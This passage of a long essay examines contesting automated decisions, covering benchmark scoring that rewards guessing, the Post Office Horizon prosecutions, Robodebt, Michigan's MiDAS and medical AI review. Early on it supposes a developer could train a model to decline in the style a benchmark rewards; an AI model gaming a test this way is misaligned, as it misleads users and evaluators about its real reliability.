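| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini ranks above the more cautious model, although it made almost three times as many errors. The cautious model still should have declined more often, since it answered 48% of the questions and got more than half of those wrong.

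The researchers proposed telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering improves the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% sure. The bank's referral rule is equivalent, with its 2.5% threshold corresponding to a target of 97.5% and a penalty of 39 points. The bank loses a net 1,950 euros each time it wrongly skips a review, which is also 39 times the 50 euros it saves each time it rightly skips one.

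The argument explains why developers have had little reason to reward doubt, but it doesn't prove that new scoring would make models well calibrated on unfamiliar work. A developer could train a model to decline in the style that a benchmark rewards. Users who prefer a quick answer to "I don't know" would also still give developers a reason not to reward doubt.

### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. It held subpostmasters, who run local branches as their own businesses, responsible for any gap between Horizon's figures and the cash in the branch. The Post Office demanded that they make up shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. It brought these cases itself, so the organisation that relied on the software was also the alleged victim and the prosecutor.

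Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015 a clerk in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered a transfer of £8,000 to another branch. The screen didn't clear, the clerk pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left the branch £24,000 short on paper. Horizon displayed false shortfalls like this one the same way as real ones, with no warning that they might be errors.

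The Post Office also did not publish Horizon's limits. It knew of bugs that a subpostmaster could not have seen but did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000. A jury convicted her in 2010, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

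In 2019, in a case brought by more than 500 subpostmasters, the High Court ruled that Horizon had been unreliable. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

Counts of the convictions vary. The Ministry of Justice announcement *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* refers to "hundreds". Solicitors Journal gives more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, and the Law Gazette more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. The higher figure probably includes cases that other prosecutors brought.

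By 31 July 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, according to the government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). About £387 million of this went through the two schemes for people with convictions. Most of the rest went to subpostmasters who had shortfalls but no conviction, many of whom had made up the losses with their own money. Better rules of evidence would have come too late for anyone who paid before their case reached a court.

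### Presuming that the computer was right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule comes from older cases about machines. In *Computer says guilty*, the legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) gives the classic version, in which courts presume that "mechanical instruments" were in order at the time in question.

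Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to keep computer evidence out of court unless the party using it showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the evidence inaccurate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, a change the Post Office had argued for. The repeal took effect in 2000, as the Horizon prosecutions began. According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall thinks the commission was wrong to believe that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. For example, a bug can duplicate a payment without the operator seeing it or typing anything wrong.

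A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but the subpostmasters could not point to a fault until they saw error records that Fujitsu and the Post Office held. People without access to evidence faced the same difficulty in Stewart's collection of legal cases, but the subpostmasters risked prison.

The old rule, section 69, might not have saved the people wrongly convicted in the Post Office Horizon cases. The House of Lords held in *R v Shephard* (1993) that someone familiar with a computer's operation could satisfy section 69 without being a computer expert, and accepted a store detective's evidence about shop tills. A Post Office employee might well have given similar evidence about Horizon. The Ministry of Justice blames the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption can't stop a party from misleading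 a court.

That is true, but the two problems reinforced each other. A prosecutor who has to prove that software works must at least ask its supplier about known faults and call a witness whom the defence can question about them. The presumption let the Post Office skip both steps unless the defence had already found something wrong.

### What the government has done since January 2025

The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ran from 21 January to April 2025. It asked, among other things, what should count as computer evidence, since a text message that a phone stores differs from a balance that software calculates. The research project PROBabLE Futures (2025) suggested a category of "software-generated digital evidence" for the direct output of a computer process, and divided systems into rule-based or regulated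 systems, semi-automated systems, and complex probabilistic AI. The distinction between storing and calculating is useful, but sorting systems by complexity needs more care, because Horizon was accounting software and contained no AI.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, tried to abolish the presumption through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

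The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, opposed this in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). She said that prosecutors rely on some kind of computer evidence in an estimated 90% of criminal cases, and that most of it is uncontroversial, such as CCTV. She said defence lawyers would make prosecutors prove that every device worked. In rape and domestic abuse cases, that could require statements from foreign social media companies, which the British police can't compel to provide them. She also said that respondents to the call for evidence had disagreed about whether there was a problem.

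Her objection is weaker against the final amendment, which would have admitted unchallenged evidence automatically. But she had worked as a defence lawyer and expected lawyers to challenge whatever they could. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, had pointed out earlier in the debate that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function. Levitt answered that the comparison needed more work.

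Instead of legislating, she promised to have the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, draft safeguards and stronger disclosure duties for cases that computer-generated evidence could decide. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill had become law without it by the time the committee met on 1 May. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Members had also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked.

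The government's approach therefore keeps the presumption and tries to make it easier to rebut. Levitt said that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working accurately. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how defendants are supposed to raise such an issue without access to the system. Requiring prosecutors to disclose known faults at the start would solve this, but requiring disclosure only after the defendant had identified a fault would not have helped Misra.

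Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would hold machine output that a party offers without an expert to the reliability standard for expert testimony, except for output from simple instruments such as thermometers. Critics objected that the rule could cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that poorer litigants couldn't afford the experts. In June 2026 the responsible committee sent it back for revision, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

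The Post Office is opposing appeals against convictions linked to Capture, the software that some branches used before Horizon. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, argues that it isn't clear how far those cases relied on Capture, and that other evidence may support the convictions. The government's Horizon compensation advisers rejected this argument in June, as Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. Railton could be right about a particular case, because a conviction involving faulty software isn't necessarily wrong. But the body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice has examined the cases and sent them to the Court of Appeal, which can decide them without the Post Office's help.

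### Doubt that changes nothing

A bank can calibrate its system well and still display the result where nobody reads it. Displaying the system's doubt can help, as it seems to have done in the earlier trial of traffic-light ratings for ChatGPT's advice, but the physicians in that trial had only six cases each. In the bank's 4% group, 24 of every 25 warnings concern a correct refusal, and an officer who sees hundreds of them will probably stop paying attention. The officer may also start to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a decision is right, which would make confident errors even harder to catch.

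Warnings can also shift blame from the developer to the officer who reviews the case. If she confirms a refusal that the software marked as doubtful, she will be on record as having ignored a warning, even if she had only 72 seconds to deal with it. A developer who expects disputes therefore has a reason to mark too many cases. The bank can resist this by measuring how often the marked cases turn out to be wrong, and by refusing warnings that it hasn't paid anyone to investigate.

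An organisation can shift the burden even more easily onto the person affected. A general notice that an AI system can make mistakes doesn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, because it appears beside both. It does let the organisation argue that it gave a warning. The subpostmasters didn't get even this notice, and they had to explain shortfalls that they couldn't investigate.

When a result is doubtful, the organisation should bear the burden by delaying any harmful action until someone has resolved the doubt. This works well for benefits, because payments can continue in the meantime. It helps less with a car loan, because delaying a refusal still leaves the applicant without a car. It would help her more if the lender asked before deciding, "This debt is registered at an address you haven't given us. Is it yours?"

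## What happens when an institution ignores the errors that appeals reveal?

A successful appeal corrects one decision. If a faulty rule caused the error, it has probably harmed many other people, and someone has to find them. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, nobody did so for years. From 2015 to 2019, the government used an unlawful calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. Unlike the British subpostmasters, who had struggled to prove that Horizon was at fault, many Australians persuaded a tribunal that their debts were unfounded. The government corrected those cases but kept using the calculation.

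### How averaging creates a debt

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing for a while gets help during that time. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, relied on recipients to report these earnings. Employers also reported earnings to the tax office, but often only as an annual total.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, which is $2,000 a fortnight. Her job ends, and she lawfully receives benefits from January to June. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year without saying when she earned it, and Robodebt's software divides the total by 26 fortnights.

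| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What she reported | Nothing, as she wasn't claiming | $0 |
| What the software assumed | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose, to simplify, that her benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. On an income of $1,000 a fortnight she would have been entitled to only $50, so the software calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights. She receives a bill for $5,850 plus a 10% penalty, or $6,435 in all, although she owes nothing.

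Someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming would have the same annual total, and would really owe the $5,850. The total is therefore a good reason to ask questions, but it can't show which of the two she is. More precise dates from the employer would have resolved her case, but not that of a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had compared tax data with recipients' reports for years before Robodebt. It used the discrepancies to pick about 20,000 files a year for officers to investigate. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't resolve the matter, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. Robodebt targeted 866,857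 discrepancies from three financial years and left out most of this work.

### The recipient has to disprove it

The department now sent people the annual figure and told them to explain it online. If they didn't reply, or their explanation didn't satisfy the department, the software averaged the income and raised a debt. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people towards the website.

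Some of the earnings were five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many former recipients had moved and never saw the letter. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots had made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averaging. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

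Replying could also get people into trouble. If the woman in the example logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the software would average that amount. The debt notice didn't explain the calculation.

The department had moved the burden of proof to people less able to meet it. It had the legal power to obtain pay records from employers, but a former waitress whose café had closed did not, and she might not have had the payslips either.

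### Hundreds of unpublished rulings

People could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review a debt. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, a 2024 speech he gave as the tribunal's president, Justice Kyrou cites the Commission's count of the tribunal's first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022. Tribunal members questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114, so 79% of these decisions went against the department on this point. The count includes decisions made after averaging ended, so some may have come too late to stop it.

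Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the clearest rulings on 8 March 2017. He had sent the department specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing, but it left two of the questions unanswered and didn't attend. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment, and told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records. The department's lawyers found no error of law in his decision, so it did not appeal. The department followed the tribunal's directions in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income.

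The tribunal's procedures made that easy. First-level hearings took place in private, usually without the department, and the tribunal didn't publish the results. Recipients who had won had no reason to seek a second-level review, which would usually have produced a public ruling. The department had reason to seek one if it believed that averaging was lawful, but in May 2018 an official advised against a challenge because it would put the method "squarely into the public arena".

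The department also did not tell tribunal members about earlier cases it had lost, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. It defended averaging partly by pointing out that members disagreed about it. Some of them might have agreed sooner if they had known what their colleagues had decided and that the department had not appealed.

The rulings had little effect inside the government either. The head of the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had a legal duty to take account of relevant rulings but did not receive them. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted that she had never read an important 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). The head of Human Services heard about one of Carney's rulings in early 2018. She requested a copy and asked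 whether the department had made an error. The department's chief lawyer sent her the ruling and told her it had not, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

### How the other checks failed

In 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

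The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, looked into the scheme in early 2017. Officials gave him the 2014 advice but falsely told him that the department had since changed the process to address the lawyers' concerns. He reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers then cited his report against their critics. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the firm but never had the advice finalised or acted on it.

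The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading Social Services officers during preparation of the 2015 proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people investigated. The Commission did not refer the two officials for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

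Two lawsuits ended the averaging. In February 2019, a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department used other evidence to reduce the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady income. The government settled Amato's case on terms that included a court declaration to that effect. On 19 November 2019, 32 months after Carney's ruling, it announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

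### The bill for Robodebt

The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, but ended up returning and cancelling more than that.

| Measure | Amount | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds announced in 2020 | $746 million | About 381,000 people |
| Debts written off | $1.751 billion | People with debts based wholly or partly on averaging |
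| First class action settlement, paid in 2022 | About $112 million | Members of the class action |
| Additional settlement, approved on 23 June 2026 | $475 million | About 125,000 registered claimants |

Some of the 381,000 people who received refunds had originally been overpaid, but the government refunded them because it had never properly established by how much.

InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) describes a "$1.8 billion-plus payout" in 2020, but most of that figure seems to be cancelled debts rather than money people received. The $475 million announced in September 2025 is new compensation, an average of $3,800 for each of the 125,000 claimants SBS reports. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who choose an individual assessment will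 wait until at least mid-2028.

The claimants' lawyers had reopened the case in September 2024 because the royal commission had uncovered information that the court didn't have when it approved the first settlement. A change of government may also have made the second settlement easier to reach. But the first settlement was for $112 million and the second added $475 million, which suggests that people who settle before seeing an agency's internal documents may accept far too little.

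### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with MiDAS, a computer system it introduced in October 2013. MiDAS looked for conflicts between what claimants and their employers had reported. In some cases it spread a person's earnings evenly over the weeks of a quarter, so someone who lost a job halfway through could appear to have hidden wages while claiming benefits.

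Robodebt treated such people as owing money, but MiDAS could also find them guilty of fraud. It sent them a questionnaire and could automatically find against anyone who did not reply within ten days. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency often posted its notices to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. Many learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the deadline had passed.

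The agency stopped letting MiDAS find fraud on its own in August 2015 and later reviewed the system's findings. It reversed 93% of the first 22,427 it examined, and 85% of all 40,195 fully automated findings. Staff had been involved in another 22,589 findings, of which 44% were wrong, still an appalling error rate. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, so we can't credit the staff with the whole improvement.

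These percentages are more informative than the overturn rates in health insurance, because the agency reviewed the cases of people who hadn't appealed as well as those who had. But they describe only the fraud findings, not all the claims MiDAS handled.

In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

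### Simple rules and learned models

The faults described here involved simple rules rather than machine learning, though discussions of AI often cite both cases. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* distinguishes systems that apply a fixed formula from those that use machine learning to predict. Robodebt's central error was dividing by the wrong number of fortnights. In Michigan, the system also followed fixed instructions when it spread income and automatically found against people who didn't reply, so neither agency can blame these faults on a model too opaque to understand.

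If a fixed rule is wrong, the agency can search its records for every case that used it. If a learned model wrongly refuses someone, it is less clear which other cases share the fault. The agency would probably have to correct the model, rerun the old cases, and have people examine those whose results changed.

### From one corrected case to a corrected rule

The Commission's 431 rulings amount to about one for every 880 people who received a refund. Even if the department had carried out every ruling, it would have helped almost none of those affected. An institution needs several further duties and powers to use rulings on individual cases to correct the rule itself.

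The institution first has to publish rulings that raise a general point, with names removed. If Carney's decision had been published, recipients would have known what to argue, and tribunal members could have followed it or explained why they didn't.

The institution also has to count reversals by cause. Suppose a tribunal cancels 100 debts in a month. If the reasons include lost payslips, misread dates and new medical evidence, the agency may just have a lot of difficult cases. If averaging is a reason for 80 of the 100 cancellations, the agency has a faulty rule. The overturn rate could be the same either way.

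The institution then needs a **duty to reopen similar cases**, including those of people who never appealed. Human Services could identify these people, since it knew how many of its debts relied on averaging. The duty is harder to design when tribunal members disagree, as they did here, because a single ruling might be wrong and refunding everyone on that basis would be unreasonable. But the law could give an agency a fixed period to either appeal a ruling or apply it to every similar case. That would have prevented the department from accepting each defeat and carrying on, as it did.

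Finally, someone needs the power to suspend the system while the question is open. In late 2016 Robodebt was sending 20,000 notifications a week, so every month of delay exposed some 80,000 more people. The department was evidently able to stop, because it paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, then resumed after the Ombudsman's report. An outside body should hold this power, since the officials running a scheme may have promised ministers that it will save money.

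Suspending Robodebt would have done little harm, because debts from years earlier could wait a few more months. But it would be dangerous to suspend software that approves benefits unless payments continued some other way.

### Should agencies have to win approval first?

All these measures begin after someone has suffered harm. Green, who doubts that people can reliably check a machine's individual decisions, would require agencies to justify a system before using it. He calls this institutional oversight, and it has two stages.

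First, the agency explains in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or doesn't suit the task, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency proposes human review as a safeguard, it must provide evidence that such review works. The agency then publishes this justification, which must pass a democratic public review before the agency can use the system. Green hopes this would stop agencies from using a nominal reviewer to excuse a bad system and then blaming that person for its errors.

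Robodebt strongly supports the proposal. Anyone reading an honest description of averaging could have asked what happened to people who worked for only part of the year. Social Services' lawyers had already raised the legal problem. The Commission thought Parliament and the public would have opposed a law to authorise averaging, which may be why officials preferred to avoid the question.

But Cabinet ministers, who answer to an elected parliament, did approve the scheme, based on a proposal that left out the scheme's most important feature. A public approval process would have given outsiders a chance to notice the omission, though they too would have depended on what the agency chose to describe.

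More generally, nobody can foresee every fault. Drawing on decades of research into industrial accidents, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsafe at any AUC* that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system to prevent it. Accidents can also happen because parts interact, even when every part works as intended. Robodebt's software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match. A public review of the policy might well have missed both faults.

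The same paper also supports Green, because it argues that in many disasters people knew of the danger beforehand and failed to act. Averaging was one such danger. Prior approval is good at catching faults that an agency knows about and would rather not discuss, while the count of reversals by cause is better at catching faults that nobody expected. An approval would combine the two if it expired after, say, two years and the agency could renew it only by publishing that count.

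### What Australia had changed by late 2026

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the recommendations it counted, at least in principle, although the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists 57. It has made the most progress on appeals. A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and Kyrou describes five changes that Parliament was then considering and that the new tribunal's law was meant to bring:

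- its president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that appear in its cases;
- a senior panel can decide important cases, and most other members must consider its decisions in similar ones;
- a revived Administrative Review Council can investigate systemic problems, and the Attorney-General must present its reports to Parliament;
- the tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing;
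- it must publish decisions that involve significant legal conclusions or have significant implications for policy or administration.

Kyrou is confident that the five changes together would have stopped Robodebt, and thinks the tribunal would have acted by March 2017. He concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling the test case, but says the president could still have alerted ministers and the Council. The Council's public reports seem more valuable than a warning to ministers, because ministers were defending the scheme in 2017. None of the changes requires an agency to reopen the cases of people who didn't appeal, or gives the tribunal power to suspend a system.

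Progress on automation itself has been slower. The Commission had recommended that the government consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with published rules and a clear path to review, and a body to audit the systems. The government held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025, which the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises. In July 2026 it put the Attorney-General in charge of work on a framework. As of 5 November, it had not said when it would publish a draft, according to the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

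Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would implement both of the Commission's recommendations on automation, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), an article on Chaney's website, reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards.

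Some smaller measures are in place or about to start. OPC's official drafting guidance, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), states that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision under that legislation. *Automated Decision Making* (Gregor, 2025) explains that privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions from 10 December 2026. The information regulator examined 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*.

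Meanwhile the government has introduced another system that staff can't correct. Since November 2025 assessors have had to let software classify how much support older people need at home, based on information the assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that some people who asked for reassessment because their health had worsened received a lower classification, and that the assessors could not override it. The health department had received 834 requests for internal review, but that figure doesn't show how many classifications were wrong. A review may not correct a wrong classification because, according to an opinion article in The New Daily (2026), a reviewer at the department or the new tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the same software decides again.

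In October 2026 the Ombudsman called the tool unreasonable and unfair, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. He wanted the law to let assessors correct its mistakes themselves. He doubted that a procedure announced in July, which lets them refer errors to the department, would be enough. The Senate had already passed a bill to give assessors the power to make corrections, but the lower house had not passed it when iTnews reported on it in July.

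## Should the reviewer be a person at all?

Australia's Ombudsman wants assessors to be able to correct the aged-care software, and most governments would agree with him in principle. *The right to human decision*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed human review of important AI decisions, with the final say left to a person. But human reviewers miss many errors and add some of their own, which raises the questions of what the person is there for and whether another machine could do the job better.

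### Contesting, opting out and excluding

The paper distinguishes three forms of the right:

- contesting a machine's decision before a human reviewer;
- opting out, so that a person decides instead of the machine;
- excluding machines entirely from particular kinds of decision.

The woman who wanted the car loan could contest her refusal once she had learned about the stranger's debt. To opt out, she would have to ask for a loan officer before anyone knew the software would get her case wrong, and the officer might make the same mistake from the same credit file. A ban on automated lending would cover applicants who neither contest a decision nor opt out. It would also stop someone from choosing software over a loan officer who dislikes her accent.

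*Position*, a 2025 paper on AI and due process, argues that AI in its current form can't guarantee people's right to understand and openly contest a decision, and so should not make decisions that carry this right. Wisconsin's Supreme Court took a milder view in 2016, letting judges consider a risk score when assessing whether an offender could safely live under supervision in the community, but not as the deciding factor. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge in the loop.

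All three forms depend on telling a human decision from a machine's. People choose a system's data and its goal, so every automated decision contains some human judgement. Huq concludes that the right means something only if a person exercises judgement after the software has classified the individual. Even that is getting harder to establish. If a loan officer pastes the woman's appeal into a chatbot and adopts its answer, it is unclear who decided. Colorado's August proposal avoided the problem by keeping automated decision-making technology out of the review, but such a ban could also rule out tools that make reviewers more accurate.

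### The case for a person

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that Americans should have an individual right, modelled on due process, to contest AI decisions. They want this right in addition to the regulation of whole systems, which American proposals have focused on.

They sort the possible designs along two axes, from firm rules to flexible standards and from procedure to substantive rights. For the car loan, "reply within 30 days" would be a procedural rule and "give her a fair chance to respond" a procedural standard. "Ignore any debt that nobody can document" would be a substantive rule, and "reverse unreasonable refusals" a substantive standard. The choice affects how much a person is needed, because software could apply the rule about undocumented debts quite easily, but someone has to decide what counts as unreasonable.

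One reason to want a person is that rules learned from data fit common cases best. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that people should be able to contest the blanket use of such a rule without the organisation having to abandon it. Suppose the woman with the car had also missed three payments in the year she nursed her dying father. The training data may include too few similar applicants to show how they fare afterwards, while a loan officer could understand the situation from one telephone call.

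Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also think that relying too much on quantifiable data changes the decision. A college that admits students by test scores alone, for example, no longer considers what applicants have overcome. They accept that people often review an algorithm's output badly, so their argument seems to favour having a person make the whole decision rather than review it at the end.

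Being heard can matter even to people who lose. Huq cites research that links it to greater compliance with the law afterwards, though later work has challenged the evidence.

A person can also be held accountable for a decision. Unlike software, an official who gives bad reasons has something to lose, because their employer can retrain or dismiss them.

### Catherine and Elizabeth Taylor

Huq opposes a general right to a human decision, although he opens with a story that seems to support one. An automated background check that gathered data from the web wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

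A right to human review seems likely to help Catherine, but Huq replies that people he calls Elizabeth Taylors, whose claims the system correctly refused, would also appeal. Suppose ten Catherines and 90 Elizabeths appeal. If the reviewer approves nine of the Catherines and ten of the Elizabeths, the appeals correct nine errors and create ten. Those who appeal may also be the people with the most money or education rather than the best cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who contest their children's deservedly low grades and persuade a fallible reviewer to raise them.

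Huq's main real-world example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too. More variation doesn't prove more error, since judges might have been responding to real differences between offenders. But one of the studies Huq cites found that a defendant could get six months more just by being assigned a harsh judge, which is hard to justify by the facts of the case.

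He also doubts that people treat claimants with more dignity than machines do. Someone who appears before a hurried official has to reveal her failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike her. An impersonal system might spare her that. People surely differ on this, which is a reason to let them choose between a person and a machine.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. By "well-calibrated" he loosely means that the system doesn't rely on flawed training data and meets the common standards of its industry. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) describes his aim as better decisions, whether people or machines make them. On this view, Catherine Taylor's complaint depends on whether the system was flawed, which a single mistake isn't enough to show. Huq points out that criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions too.

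Criminal courts also hear appeals, though. Suppose a scoring system meets every industry standard but still lists a stranger's debt in one woman's file, and she has documents that prove the mistake. Huq would want the lender to improve the system for everybody. The lender should do that, but she also needs her own file corrected in time to buy a car this month. A single case can also reveal that a system is flawed, as Huq briefly concedes and as happened with Carney's ruling on Robodebt.

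Huq argues more convincingly that unusual facts don't matter if the law has already listed the facts that count. A driver who breaks a 50-mile-an-hour limit gains nothing by showing that the road was empty, though that might help under a rule to "drive reasonably". Huq's argument depends on the software applying the right list. In Colorado, software held cancer patients to income limits that were not in any law.

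He would keep machines away from questions with too little past data, questions about causes, and decisions with a moral component, which include much of what courts do. But he had in mind the machine learning of 2020, which mostly predicted an outcome from a fixed set of facts. Language models can read a letter about a dying father and respond to its contents, so software can now take in facts its designers never expected. This weakens one of the better arguments for a human reviewer.

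### When the reviewer is right less often

In 2026 Washington State passed a law that requires a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026). The value of that review depends on what the physician can add. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported a study comparing the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time. The physicians, who could consult reference materials, did so 36% of the time. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

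Suppose one of these physicians reviews the system's answers to 100 of the hard cases, of which 17 are wrong. If the physician is as likely to know the answer to those 17 as to any other case, they could correct about six. The review then improves the results only if the physician changes fewer than six of the 83 correct answers, or about 7%, to wrong ones. In the dermatology trial, physicians ended up with a wrong answer in about 10% of the cases that the AI had got right. At that rate, the review would add more errors than it removed. On the emergency cases, the physician could correct up to nine answers in 100 and would introduce about eight errors, so the review might help very slightly. Even these estimates probably overstate the benefit of review, because the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too.

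A less accurate reviewer can still help if she knows something the system doesn't, and simulated cases leave out much of what a doctor would know. She can't examine the patient, see him wince when he sits down, or hear his wife disagree with his account. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the exchanges took place in writing, and that the software supplying the information could make up an answer when the file didn't contain one. The emergency cases came from patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they don't represent all emergency patients.

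The answer key for the emergency cases is also uncertain. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the case files and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. If the other files have a similar error rate, some correct answers were marked wrong and some wrong answers were marked correct.

The physicians worked alone, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle such hard cases (UA.News, *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*). The study therefore doesn't show that the system beats a good hospital, and it didn't measure whether anyone received better treatment. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which consenting patients will use the system alongside their normal care. But its AI chief expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

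MAI-DxO has several AI agents discuss each case, as a panel of doctors might. On the hard cases, GPT-5 with a short prompt scored 78.9% by itself, and the panel added only about four percentage points. On the emergency cases, the panel made no significant difference. A hospital that wants a second opinion on the system's answer should therefore look outside the panel, since models often make the same errors.

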